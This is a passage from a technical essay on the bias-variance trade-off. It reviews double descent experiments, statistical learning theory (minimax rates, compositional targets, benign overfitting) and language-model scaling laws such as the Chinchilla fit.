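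Test error can also peak during training. A large network's test error may fall, rise as the network comes close to fitting all the data, and fall again with more training. Nakkiran and colleagues explain both kinds of peak with one measure, "effective model complexity", which is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They predict a peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. The prediction is imprecise because they don't formally define "close".

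More training data can make a network worse. A translation network that comfortably fits 4,000 examples may only just fit 18,000, and test error peaks when a network can only just fit its training data. For some network sizes, test error was higher with 18,000 examples than with 4,000. Across a range of sizes, image networks trained on CIFAR-10 did no better with four times as much data.

This effect is easy to avoid, so it is a weak objection to using more data to escape the dilemma. It occurred in networks of a fixed size that trained to completion. Enlarging the network moves it away from the peak, and when training stopped at the best time, Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt performance. Early stopping also usually removed the peak in test error that appears as networks grow, though not on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

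### Variance that rises and then falls

Most double descent experiments recorded only test error, so they did not show whether changes in it came from bias or variance. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), Yang, Yu and colleagues measured the two separately in modern image networks.

They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves and trained one copy of a 34-layer network on each. Unlike in the earlier study, the training sets did not overlap. Half the squared difference between the two copies' predictions on a test image is an estimate of the variance. They repeated this for three random splits at each network width, from an eighth of the standard width to four times it.

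As the networks grew, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other network designs, image sets, amounts of data and strengths of weight decay, and when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy. They point out that the peak is also visible in the plots of *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, although that paper stresses only the decline.

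This rise and fall in variance explains several kinds of test-error curve. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, bias was much larger than variance, so total error fell steadily as networks got wider, even where variance was rising. Adding wrong labels to the training set produced double descent. With cross-entropy loss and only 10,000 training images, total error rose first and fell later.

Some theoretical papers had reported that bias peaks as well. Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to those papers' convention of fixing the training inputs and varying only the label noise, which counts part of the variance as bias. When Yang and colleagues varied the whole training set, as in the 1992 definition, they measured no peak in the bias.

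They also confirmed the exception for depth, finding that deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance. Adding layers still reduced total error because bias was the larger term at the sizes they tried, but they warn that this may not hold for very deep networks.

### Changing two things at once

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that in the simpler methods where double descent had been reported, the second descent appears because the experimenter switched from increasing one aspect of the model to increasing another.

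Decision trees are the clearest case of double descent that comes from plotting two kinds of complexity on one axis. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions. Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves until it fitted all its training data, then stopped enlarging it and began averaging it with others. When both stages are plotted on a single axis marked "complexity", the error falls, rises and falls again. The second fall is the familiar effect of averaging trees, which lowers variance at any tree size. There is no double descent when error is plotted separately against the number of leaves and the number of trees.

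Linear models change in a subtler way. Until the number of features reaches the number of training examples, each added feature gives the model another independent way to fit the data. Past that threshold, the standard solution can use only as many independent combinations of features as there are training examples, so further features improve the choice of combinations but don't increase their number.

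Curth's group then replaces the raw number of parameters with an "effective" number, which applies to methods that predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. The group squares the weights for each new input and adds them up, then averages these sums over the new inputs and multiplies by the number of training examples. For *k* nearest neighbours, each weight is 1/*k*, so with *n* examples the effective number is *n*/*k*. On the hill with seven training points, a single neighbour gives seven effective parameters and seven neighbours give one. In the experiments with trees, boosting and linear models, the effective number falls again after the threshold, and plotting error against it turns the double descent curve back into roughly a U.

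Counting effective parameters preserves the trade-off, but partly by definition. The variance from noisy labels equals the noise variance times the effective number of parameters, divided by *n*, so with a fixed amount of data, more effective parameters must mean more variance from label noise. The measure describes well how a fitted model behaves, but Geman and colleagues made a claim about hidden units, which a designer can count before training begins.

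The objection does not overturn the main results for deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues and Yang and colleagues varied only the width, so their experiments did not switch from changing one setting to changing another partway along the curve. The effective number of parameters also does not directly apply to these networks, because a trained network's prediction is not a simple weighted sum of the training labels. Widening a network may still have two effects at once, such as adding functions it could represent and making training more likely to pick a simple one. That would explain the fall in variance without contradicting it.

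*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* shows double descent in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and argues that the same explanation applies to both. In the second descent, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be easier to compress, which suggests that they have learned simpler functions. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also uses compression to study double descent.

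### From small images to language models

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, variance stops rising once the network passes a certain width. Although these image sets are small, that result is enough to refute a general law that variance rises with the number of hidden units. These experiments can't show how large a language model's variance is or how much text the model needs. They mostly held the training set fixed and changed the network, while the dilemma is about how much data it takes to make the error acceptable.

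Crediting double descent with the success of large language models would also be a mistake. Belkin and colleagues noted that ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, would need around a billion weights to reach the threshold. Many ImageNet networks were smaller than that, so they thought the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide there. Language models are probably even further below the threshold. For a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the rule puts the threshold at ten trillion weights if each token counts as one number to fit, and far higher if every possible next token counts as an output. Models trained on that much text typically have fewer than ten trillion weights. The rule comes from small networks and may be badly off at this scale, but it would have to overestimate the threshold by a wide margin for these models to be well beyond the peak.

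*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies that train language models or large image transformers at many sizes. It suggests that early stopping and the usual training method may be the reason. A model trained only once on most of its text is unlikely to fit it exactly, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks of Nakkiran and colleagues were trained on the same 50,000 images 4,000 times.

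Their translation experiments are the closest link between the two settings, because they used transformers and text. They show that the peak can also occur with language when the data are scarce and training goes on long enough. But 160,000 sentences is very little data by pretraining standards.

A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new images, but an image generator that fits its training set perfectly may just reproduce the pictures in it. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies overfitting in diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step.

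The direct test would be to pretrain a language model many times on separate corpora and compare the results. Repeated training took little compute with 200 digits and a manageable amount with half of CIFAR-10, but even one large pretraining run is very expensive.

Yang and colleagues also tested their image networks on images from outside the training distribution. Accuracy dropped, mostly because bias rose, while variance increased relatively little. Networks trained on different halves of the data largely made the same mistakes, which suggests that more data of the same kind may not fix them.

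## What mathematical theory proves about the trade-off

An experiment can show that variance falls in one family of networks on one set of images, whereas a theorem can cover every learning method, or every target of a certain kind, if its assumptions hold. The theorems on bias and variance support the pessimism of 1992 if a learner can assume only that the target is smooth, but undercut it if the target has more structure.

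### The best possible rate for smooth targets

Statisticians often judge how hard a class of targets is by its minimax error. Every method does worst on some target in the class, and the minimax error is the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve. For targets with smoothness *s* and *d* inputs, it shrinks with the number of noisy examples *n* in proportion to

*n*^(−2*s*/(2*s*+*d*))

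A smoothness of 1 means the target changes between any two inputs by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. At higher values, the target's slopes also change gradually. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) credits the rate to work by Stone in 1982. Suitably designed neural networks achieve this rate but do no better without further assumptions.

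The rate comes from balancing bias against variance. Suppose *s* is 1 and the learner divides the input space into cells of width *h*, then predicts the average label in each cell. The target varies by about *h* within a cell, so the squared bias is about *h*². A cell holds about *nh*^*d* examples, so the variance is about 1/(*nh*^*d*). Smaller cells therefore lower the bias and raise the variance. The two terms are equal when *h*^(2+*d*) is 1/*n*, which gives an error of about *n*^(−2/(2+*d*)).

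No method can beat this rate. A small bump of width *h* and height *h* added to the target affects about *nh*^*d* examples and shifts their labels by at most *h*, so the noise hides it unless *nh*^*d* × *h*² is at least about 1. The whole space can be divided into regions of width *h*, with *h* just below that limit, where each region may or may not contain a bump. No method can tell from the data which regions do, so every method makes an error of about *h*², which works out to the same rate.

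Ignoring constants, reaching an error of *e* on a target with *d* inputs takes *e*^−(1+*d*/2*s*) examples. The handwritten digits in the 1992 experiment had 256 pixels. With *s* = 1, reaching an error of 0.01 on a target with that many inputs takes 10^258 examples. If the target depends on only four variables and the learner can find them, it takes 10^6 examples. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples with four inputs, and about 7 × 10^38 times as many with 256.

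An estimate of 10^258 examples is far too high for digits, because only about 10^77 different black-and-white images of that size exist. The calculation allows each pixel any value between 0 and 1, and it assumes that inputs are spread over the whole space and that the target is the smooth function hardest to learn. Real digits fill a tiny part of that space, and the 1992 networks classified about 60% of them correctly after training on 200 examples.

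Removing the noise only reduces the number of examples needed from 10^258 to 10^256, because the learner still has to fill the gaps between examples. Extra smoothness helps more, but the function needs a smoothness of 128 before 10,000 examples are enough.

So the theorem supports Geman and colleagues only conditionally. A learner that relies on smoothness alone cannot learn an arbitrary smooth function of 256 inputs from any obtainable training set. The theorem does not establish whether reading handwriting is that kind of problem.

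### Targets built from simple parts

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, considers targets built by composition, where some functions take the results of others as inputs. (ReLU is a common type of hidden unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.) Each component function may depend on only a few variables, even if the whole target has many inputs. The component whose error shrinks most slowly sets the overall rate. If that component takes *t* variables and all the components have smoothness *s* of at least 1, the error shrinks roughly as *n*^(−2*s*/(2*s*+*t*)). The total number of inputs no longer appears in the exponent.

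Suppose a target combines 256 pixels in pairs, then combines the 128 results in pairs, and so on until one number remains after eight rounds. Each of the 255 components takes two variables, so with *s* = 1 the rate is *n*^(−1/2), and an error of 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples instead of 10^258. Parity, on which the fixed-width kernels failed in the theorem of Bengio and colleagues, is also a composition of this kind, because a machine can compute it by combining digits two at a time.

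Like 10^258, the figure of 10,000 examples should not be taken literally. Schmidt-Hieber's bound also contains a factor of about (log *n*)^3, which is probably an artefact of the proof. Keeping that factor and setting the unknown constant to 1 raises the requirement from 10,000 examples to about 7 trillion. The theory is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a particular task needs, although it is good at showing how fast the error falls as examples are added.

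The designer of such a network doesn't need to know which pixels go together or what the components compute, because one general class of networks works for every composition of the given type, as long as the depth and number of nonzero weights are suitable. This weakens the 1992 claim that somebody has to build in the important structure, although the designer still has to assume that the target is made of simple parts.

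Schmidt-Hieber compares networks with wavelet estimators, which add up fixed, localised wave shapes. The target function adds up all its inputs and applies one unknown function to the total. Networks can learn this target almost as fast as they learn a function of one variable, while wavelet estimators learn it at the slow rate for *d* variables. With 256 inputs and *s* = 1, networks need about 1,000 examples and wavelet estimators about 10^258, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The 1992 claim that networks have no advantage over other nonparametric methods is therefore false for some targets.

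*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compares networks and kernels more closely. It covers networks with one hidden layer and an unlimited number of possible hidden units, an approach that grew out of work by Barron (1993) and others. The two methods differ only in how they penalise the output weights. The network method penalises their absolute values, which encourages it to pick a few useful units. The kernel method penalises their squares, which is roughly equivalent to drawing many hidden units at random and training only the output weights.

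The kernel machine is bad at representing a target that depends on one direction in the input space. A single hidden unit can represent such a target, but the kernel machine has to spread its weight over many units, and in general no combination with a finite penalty reproduces one unit exactly. A learner that can pick its units can adapt to directions that nobody specified in advance.

Bach's error bounds show how much this kind of structure matters. The following table gives the factor by which the training set must grow to halve each bound, for 256 inputs and with logarithms ignored.

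| What the target looks like | Growth in examples |
|---|---|
| No structure beyond smoothness | about 10^78 |
| Unknown function of four unknown directions | 128 |
| Sum of unknown functions, each of one direction | 16 |
| Network with a fixed number of hidden units | 4 |
| Linear function | 4 |

These results concern how much information the data contain, but they do not show that a practical training method can extract it. Bach found no algorithm that provably achieves the bounds in a reasonable time, because finding the best unit to add next can be very hard. Schmidt-Hieber's networks reach the fast rate only if training gets close to the lowest error that any network in the class could have on the training set, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to do so.

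In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) review many problems in which the data contain enough information to find the answer, but no known fast algorithm can find it without more data or a stronger signal. One example is finding a small, fully connected group planted in a large random network. Gradient-based training can also get stuck in some problems even when a good solution exists.

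A form of the trade-off also remains in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem. The networks may have far more potential weights than examples, but most of the weights must be zero, and the number of nonzero weights must balance squared bias against variance. In the example with 256 pixels and 10,000 examples, that number is on the order of a thousand. Practitioners usually let almost every weight vary, so the low variance of their networks needs a different explanation.

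### Choosing among many perfect fits

Older theory gave little reason to expect very large networks to generalize well. One standard bound, which Neal quotes, limits the gap between true and training error to about √(log *N* / 2*n*), where *N* is the number of functions the model can express and *n* is the number of training examples. A network with a million weights stored as 32-bit numbers can express up to 2^32,000,000 functions. With 60,000 training examples, the bound allows a gap of 13.6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take more than a billion examples.

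Such a worst-case bound does not account for which function training produces. The simplest setting in which to study this is linear regression, where the model multiplies each of *p* features by a weight and adds the results. If there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly.

The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all exactly fit a single example with features 1 and 2 and the label 5. Their squared lengths are 25, 10 and 5. The shortest of all exact fits is (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. Ordinary training finds this solution without any rule favoring short weights. It starts with both weights at zero, and each step moves them in the direction of the example's features, (1, 2), until the error disappears. Training also finds the minimum-norm solution with many examples, as long as it starts from zero and takes small enough steps.

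Adding features can make this solution less sensitive to noise. If the label in the example changes by one unit, the minimum-norm weight vector moves a distance of 0.45. With a third feature, also equal to 2, it moves only 0.33, because three weights fit the label instead of two.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, work out the resulting bias and variance. In their simplest case the features are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the truth is itself linear. Its weights have squared length *r*², and the labels have noise variance σ². As *n* and *p* both grow, with the ratio *p*/*n* approaching *g*, the error apart from noise has these parts:

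- Below *g* = 1, the squared bias is 0 and the variance is σ²*g*/(1 − *g*).
- Above *g* = 1, the squared bias is *r*²(1 − 1/*g*) and the variance is σ²/(*g* − 1).

The bias formula holds because training moves the weights only in directions spanned by the *n* examples. Those directions account for *n* of the *p* dimensions, so on average the solution misses a fraction 1 − *n*/*p* of the squared length of the true weights.

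The next table uses *r*² = 4 and σ² = 1. The second column gives the number of examples at each ratio for a model with 1,000 weights. The last column adds a ridge penalty at the strength that gives the lowest error. A ridge penalty is weight decay for linear regression, and it is proportional to the squared length of the model's weights.

| *g* | Examples for 1,000 weights | Squared bias | Variance | Sum | Sum with best ridge penalty |
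|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 500 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 3.69 |

Without the penalty, the error has the same peak that experimenters measured in neural networks, and it grows without limit as *g* approaches 1. Past the peak, variance falls because training converges to the exact fit with the smallest norm among many.

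But bias rises as variance falls, so this model also has a trade-off past the peak, in the opposite direction from the one Geman and colleagues described. The best oversized model, at *g* = 2, has three times the error of the model at *g* = 0.5. At *g* = 10, the error is only slightly below 4, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

Hastie and colleagues average only over the noise in the labels. The 1992 definition also averages over the inputs. If the features are normally distributed, using that definition would change the squared bias at *g* = 2 from 2 to 1 and the variance from 1 to 2. Bias would still rise with *g* past the peak, and variance would still fall.

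The table is more relevant to the dilemma when read from the bottom up, which shows how a fixed model's error changes as it receives more data. Going from 500 to 909 examples more than triples the error, so more data can make predictions worse even in linear regression. After the peak the error falls again, but reaching 0.1 takes 11,000 examples, or 11 for each weight. Having more weights than examples does not reduce this requirement if the true function depends on all the features equally.

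A well-chosen penalty removes the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with normally distributed, independent features and the best ridge penalty, more examples never increase the expected error. The best penalty strength is *p*σ²/*r*², regardless of the number of examples. With each extra example, the data constrain the weights at least as tightly in every direction, and with this penalty the expected error falls as those constraints tighten.

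They also prove that larger models are never worse in a related setting, where a model is given a random selection of directions from a larger set of features. Their counterexample shows that this guarantee can fail when the features are not normally distributed and the amount of noise depends on the input. Still, these results suggest that the peak comes from a failure to regularise, which agrees with the experiments in which early stopping removed it. Hastie and colleagues show that, in the simple model, choosing the penalty by testing on held-out examples works as well in the limit as knowing the best value. Even with the penalty, too little data leaves a large error, which is 2.56 out of a possible 4 when there are half as many examples as weights.

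### When oversized models win

In the simplest linear model, a larger *p* makes the problem harder because there are more true weights to estimate. But practitioners usually enlarge a network while the task stays the same. Hastie and colleagues model this more closely by leaving out some of the relevant features. Adding features then supplies missing information, so bias and variance can both fall past the peak. If the signal is stronger than the noise and added features supply the missing information slowly enough, the lowest error occurs in a model with more parameters than training examples.

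Large models do even better when a few hidden variables underlie both the features and the label. In one of their examples, the label depends on 20 hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy mixture of those 20. Each extra feature is then another measurement of the same variables, and the measurement noise averages out. Past the peak, the error falls steadily as features are added and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many. The best ridge penalty in a very large model of this kind is zero, because the noise in the features already acts as a penalty.

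Pixels resemble such features because many of them respond to the same few properties of a letter, such as its position and size. If real data are like this, enlarging the model is harmless or helpful, and the number of examples needed depends mainly on the hidden variables. The theorem does not establish that real data are like this, but it shows that variance and bias can fall together for reasons that are not specific to neural networks.

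Fitting the training data perfectly also means fitting its noise. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proves that this does little harm when the inputs vary widely in a few directions and only slightly in a huge number of others. The minimum-norm solution can then use the high-variance directions to fit the signal and the low-variance ones to fit the noise, where it has little effect on predictions.

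Up to constants, the noise adds σ²(*k*/*n* + *n*/*R*) to the error. Here *k* is the number of strong directions and *R* is the effective number of weak ones, which is the plain count if they all have the same spread. The conditions for harmless fitting are as follows:

- The strong directions are far fewer than the examples, so *k*/*n* is small.
- The weak directions are effectively far more numerous than the examples, so *n*/*R* is small.
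- The total spread of all directions, divided by the largest single spread, is far below *n*. Otherwise the weak directions swamp the signal.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with a spread of 1 each, and 100,000 weak ones with a spread of 0.001 each. Label noise with variance σ² adds about 0.01σ² to the prediction error through the strong directions and the same amount through the weak ones. The total spread is 110 times the largest single spread, well below the number of examples. The model fits every noisy label, but the noise has almost no effect on its predictions for new data. With only 1,000 weak directions, the noise would be spread across too few of them, and fitting the labels perfectly would make those predictions substantially worse.

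The independent features in the table fail this test. All their directions have the same spread, so the total spread divided by the largest is *p*. But *p* would have to be far above *n* to hide the noise and far below *n* to preserve the signal. This is why, at *g* = 10, variance nearly vanished but the model had learned almost nothing.

Whether overfitting is harmless therefore depends on the data, and using a large model does not guarantee it. Bartlett and colleagues find that harmless overfitting is rare when the inputs vary in infinitely many directions and the pattern of spreads along those directions is fixed, because the spreads must shrink from one direction to the next at almost exactly one rate. It is much more common when the number of directions is finite but very large, for instance when all the features have the same small amount of noise.

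*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies exact fits that minimise a measure of the weights' size other than ordinary length, such as the sum of their absolute values. For some of these measures, the conditions under which an exact fit is harmless can be very different when the inputs are not normally distributed. This is a reason for caution about results that assume normal inputs, since text and images are far from normally distributed.

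### Trade-offs that no method escapes

The linear results show that the number of weights predicts variance poorly. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020) prove in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* that a learner must still balance bias and variance in several standard problems, whatever method it uses and however many weights it has. Some authors have questioned whether learners need to balance the two at all.

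The proof starts from pairs of possible true values that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the true value of some quantity is either 0 or 0.1, and the data consist of one measurement with a noise variance of 1. The two cases produce almost the same data, but an unbiased estimator must average 0 in one and 0.1 in the other. It therefore has to react strongly to small differences in the data, most of which are noise. By the inequality that Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber use, its variance is at least 0.995. An estimator with lower variance must have averages that differ by less than 0.1 between the two cases, which makes it biased.

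For an unknown smooth curve observed with noise, the same reasoning limits how small bias and variance can both be along the whole curve. With smoothness 1 and a wide enough class of curves, the worst-case bias multiplied by the worst-case variance is at least 1/(8*n*). Here bias means the square root of the average squared bias along the curve.

With a million examples, a bias of 0.004 comes with a variance of at least 0.000031, and the smallest possible total error is about 0.000047. A method that cuts its bias to 0.0004 has a variance of at least 0.00031, so its worst-case error is more than six times that minimum. These limits hold for any architecture, training method or penalty. Total error falls at the best possible rate only if worst-case squared bias and worst-case variance shrink at the same speed.

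This result confirms Geman and colleagues' claim that the limits apply to every nonparametric method, including neural networks. It does not support their claim about hidden units. The theorem compares methods by their bias and variance, not their size, so a wider network can have lower variance than a narrow one without violating it. The theorem also allows more data to help considerably, since the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

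The theorem concerns the worst curve in a class, and a method can do much better on a particular one. An example is the James-Stein estimator, which shrinks a set of noisy measurements towards zero. Given 100 measurements with a noise variance of 1, reporting them unchanged gives a total squared error of 100 on average. The James-Stein estimator never has a higher expected error than that, and if all the true values are zero, its expected error is at most 2. Bias and variance are then both small, because shrinking the measurements towards zero moves them closer to the true values. Geman and colleagues hoped designers would find harmless biases of this kind.

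The trade-off also varies with the type of problem. Ordinary models with few parameters and plenty of data may have no bias and little variance. In sparse problems, where most of the unknown values are exactly zero, a method can reach the best rate with variance much smaller than its squared bias, so the two don't need to balance. *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023) notes that the trade-off does not always hold for these problems. It also studies the trade-off with variance replaced by the average absolute distance from the mean prediction.

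### From these models to trained transformers

The linear theory is relevant to neural networks that are very large and whose weights barely change during training. The output of such a network is nearly a linear function of the weight changes, so each weight acts like a fixed feature and training finds something close to a minimum-norm solution. Hastie and colleagues call this regime "lazy training" and caution that their results correspond to networks only within it. Networks usually learn their own features, which could change how bias and variance behave. Even in the lazy regime, Bartlett and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply, because it requires a kind of independence that these features lack.

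The theory of compositions, by contrast, covers networks that find useful features, but it assumes that training finds a nearly optimal sparse network and does not explain how. It also covers only plain layered networks that predict a number from independent examples, whereas a transformer learns to predict tokens that depend heavily on one another.

The results on harmless overfitting may also matter little for language models, which are unlikely to fit all their training text exactly. How fast error falls as fresh data arrive, the question behind the minimax rates, is more relevant to these models.

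Maleki and colleagues conclude that the number of dimensions is rarely the basic obstacle in high-dimensional statistics, because structure in the data can make learning possible. They also count cases where a learner has to discover that structure from the data as an open challenge. The disagreement with the 1992 paper is about nearly the same problem. Geman and colleagues were right that some structure is indispensable, and the theory of compositions shows that it can be very general. But no theorem covered here proves that ordinary training will find it in text.

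Nobody knows how many variables each component of language has or how smooth those components are, and the theory would require both to predict how much text a language model needs. But researchers can train models on different amounts of text and measure how quickly the error falls.

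## Training on very large text corpora

In 1992, somebody often had to label every example in a training set. Pretraining avoids this work because each token serves as the label for the text before it, so a document of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 examples.

Next-token prediction is otherwise classification of the kind that Geman and colleagues analysed, with every possible next token as a class. Because examples are so plentiful, text is a good test of the claim that large enough training sets exist only in theory.

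### From 200 digits to 33 trillion tokens

Each network in the 1992 digit experiment trained on 200 digits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. The models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) trained on over 30 trillion tokens, then on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, and finally on hundreds of billions from long documents.

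American companies disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the size of its text data only as "more than 10 trillion" tokens. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish such a summary using the Commission's template. The template's top band starts at 10 trillion text tokens and has no upper limit. Maynard compared 11 of these summaries in July 2026 and found six models in that band, including one with only three billion weights.

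DeepSeek's larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was trained on 165 billion tokens for every digit in a 1992 training set. The balance between data and weights has also reversed. The largest 1992 digit network had about 6,400 weights, or 32 for each training digit, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and about 21 training tokens for each weight.

These ratios overstate the progress on any one task. Each digit the network trained on in 1992 was an example of the task it had to learn, whereas a text corpus covers everything people write about. If one token in a billion bears on some task, 33 trillion tokens contain 33,000 examples of it. Tokens from the same document are also far from independent, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand tokens drawn independently.

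### How quickly more text helps

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

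*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because the next token is rarely certain. The second term is the extra loss from having only *N* weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion weights that the group trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

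In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this fit. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and found that the published constants matched them poorly. Part of the mismatch came from rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's group later confirmed. The new constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658.

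*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to runs on another web corpus, called C4, with the two exponents set equal. The three fits give these values for the data term:

| Fit | *E* | Data term at 1 trillion tokens | Data term at 30 trillion tokens | Growth in data that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 12 times |
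| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.085 | 0.025 | 6.7 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.087 | 0.026 | 7.1 times |

Because the loss is a logarithm, a data term of 0.07 means limited data lowers the probability the model assigns to the actual next token by about 7% on geometric average. With the corrected constants, the reduction at 30 trillion tokens is only about 2.4%.

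The corrected constants are more credible. They fit the reconstructed runs better, and they imply that the best use of a fixed amount of computing power is about 20 training tokens per weight, while the published constants imply about 70. Chinchilla itself was trained at about 20, and two other methods in the original study gave similar answers.

The figures for 30 trillion tokens are all extrapolations, however, to 60 times as much text as the longest run behind the original fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted and predicted runs widens. The formula also describes models that use all their weights for every token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

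It is also hard to separate the effect of data from that of model size. If every run has 20 tokens per weight, both terms shrink together, and many combinations of constants fit equally well. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) checked 24 published designs for this problem and found it in 13. The original Chinchilla runs did not have it, because their ratios ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per weight. Even so, Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error for *B* that is more than half their estimate of *B*.

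The rate of improvement is informative even if the constants are somewhat wrong. In the minimax theory, a learner that assumes only smoothness over 256 inputs needs about 7 × 10^38 times as much data to halve its error. For text, the measured factor is about 7 to 12. The two figures use different measures of error, but that could not explain so large a gap. The task of predicting text therefore has a great deal of structure that transformers can use. Geman and colleagues doubted that a general-purpose network could find such structure for itself.

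### Why the two terms are not bias and variance

The size and data terms resemble squared bias and variance, respectively, but they are different quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the formula from a similar split. Their size term is the gap between an ideal predictor and the best possible model with *N* weights, and their data term is the gap between that best model and the one that training produces from *D* tokens. Bias and variance depend on the average prediction over many training sets, which appears in neither gap.

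The data term can contain both. Suppose that a fact appears once in every ten billion tokens on average, and that a model learns it from a single appearance. Count the prediction as 1 if the model has learned the fact and 0 if it hasn't, with a true value of 1. Over many corpora of the same size, the errors are:

| Training tokens | Chance of learning the fact | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
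| 1 billion | 10% | 0.819 | 0.086 | 0.905 |
| 10 billion | 63% | 0.135 | 0.233 | 0.368 |
| 100 billion | over 99.9% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

With a billion training tokens, nearly every model lacks the fact, so the error is mostly bias, even though its only cause is a shortage of data. With ten billion, some corpora contain the fact and others don't, so most of the error is variance. The extra data increases the variance but reduces the total error.

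The formula also contains no bias-variance trade-off. For a fixed amount of data, adding weights lowers the size term without changing the data term, so the formula predicts that a larger model is always better. This is partly an assumption, because Hoffmann and colleagues took the data term to be independent of model size. They did so because theory suggests that the speed of this kind of training does not depend on the number of weights. Kricheli and colleagues mention a later law, Farseer, which adds a term linking size and data and is reported to have much smaller errors in extrapolation.

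The formula also fails for some networks trained on very little data for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar computing budgets. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per weight. Nobody has established why they did so badly, but they are the runs closest to the case that worried Geman and colleagues, a large network with little data.

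Developers do face a trade-off because computing power is limited. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to see fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to weights and shows that it barely changes with the budget if the two exponents are almost equal. Many developers now deliberately exceed this ratio by a wide margin. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a smaller model with extra training costs less to run. DeepSeek's smaller model, with 284 billion weights, was trained on about 113 tokens per weight.

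Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a better way to interpret the data term. They distinguish two ways in which loss falls as data grow:

- In variance-limited scaling, the model's size is fixed and data are plentiful. The accidents of the training set average out, and the loss approaches the model's limit with a gap proportional to 1/*D*. Doubling the data halves the gap.
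- In resolution-limited scaling, the model is so large that only the data hold it back. New examples fill in finer detail by bringing the nearest training example closer, as in nearest-neighbour prediction. The exponent for the loss is proportional to 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the surface on which the data lie, and is typically below 1.

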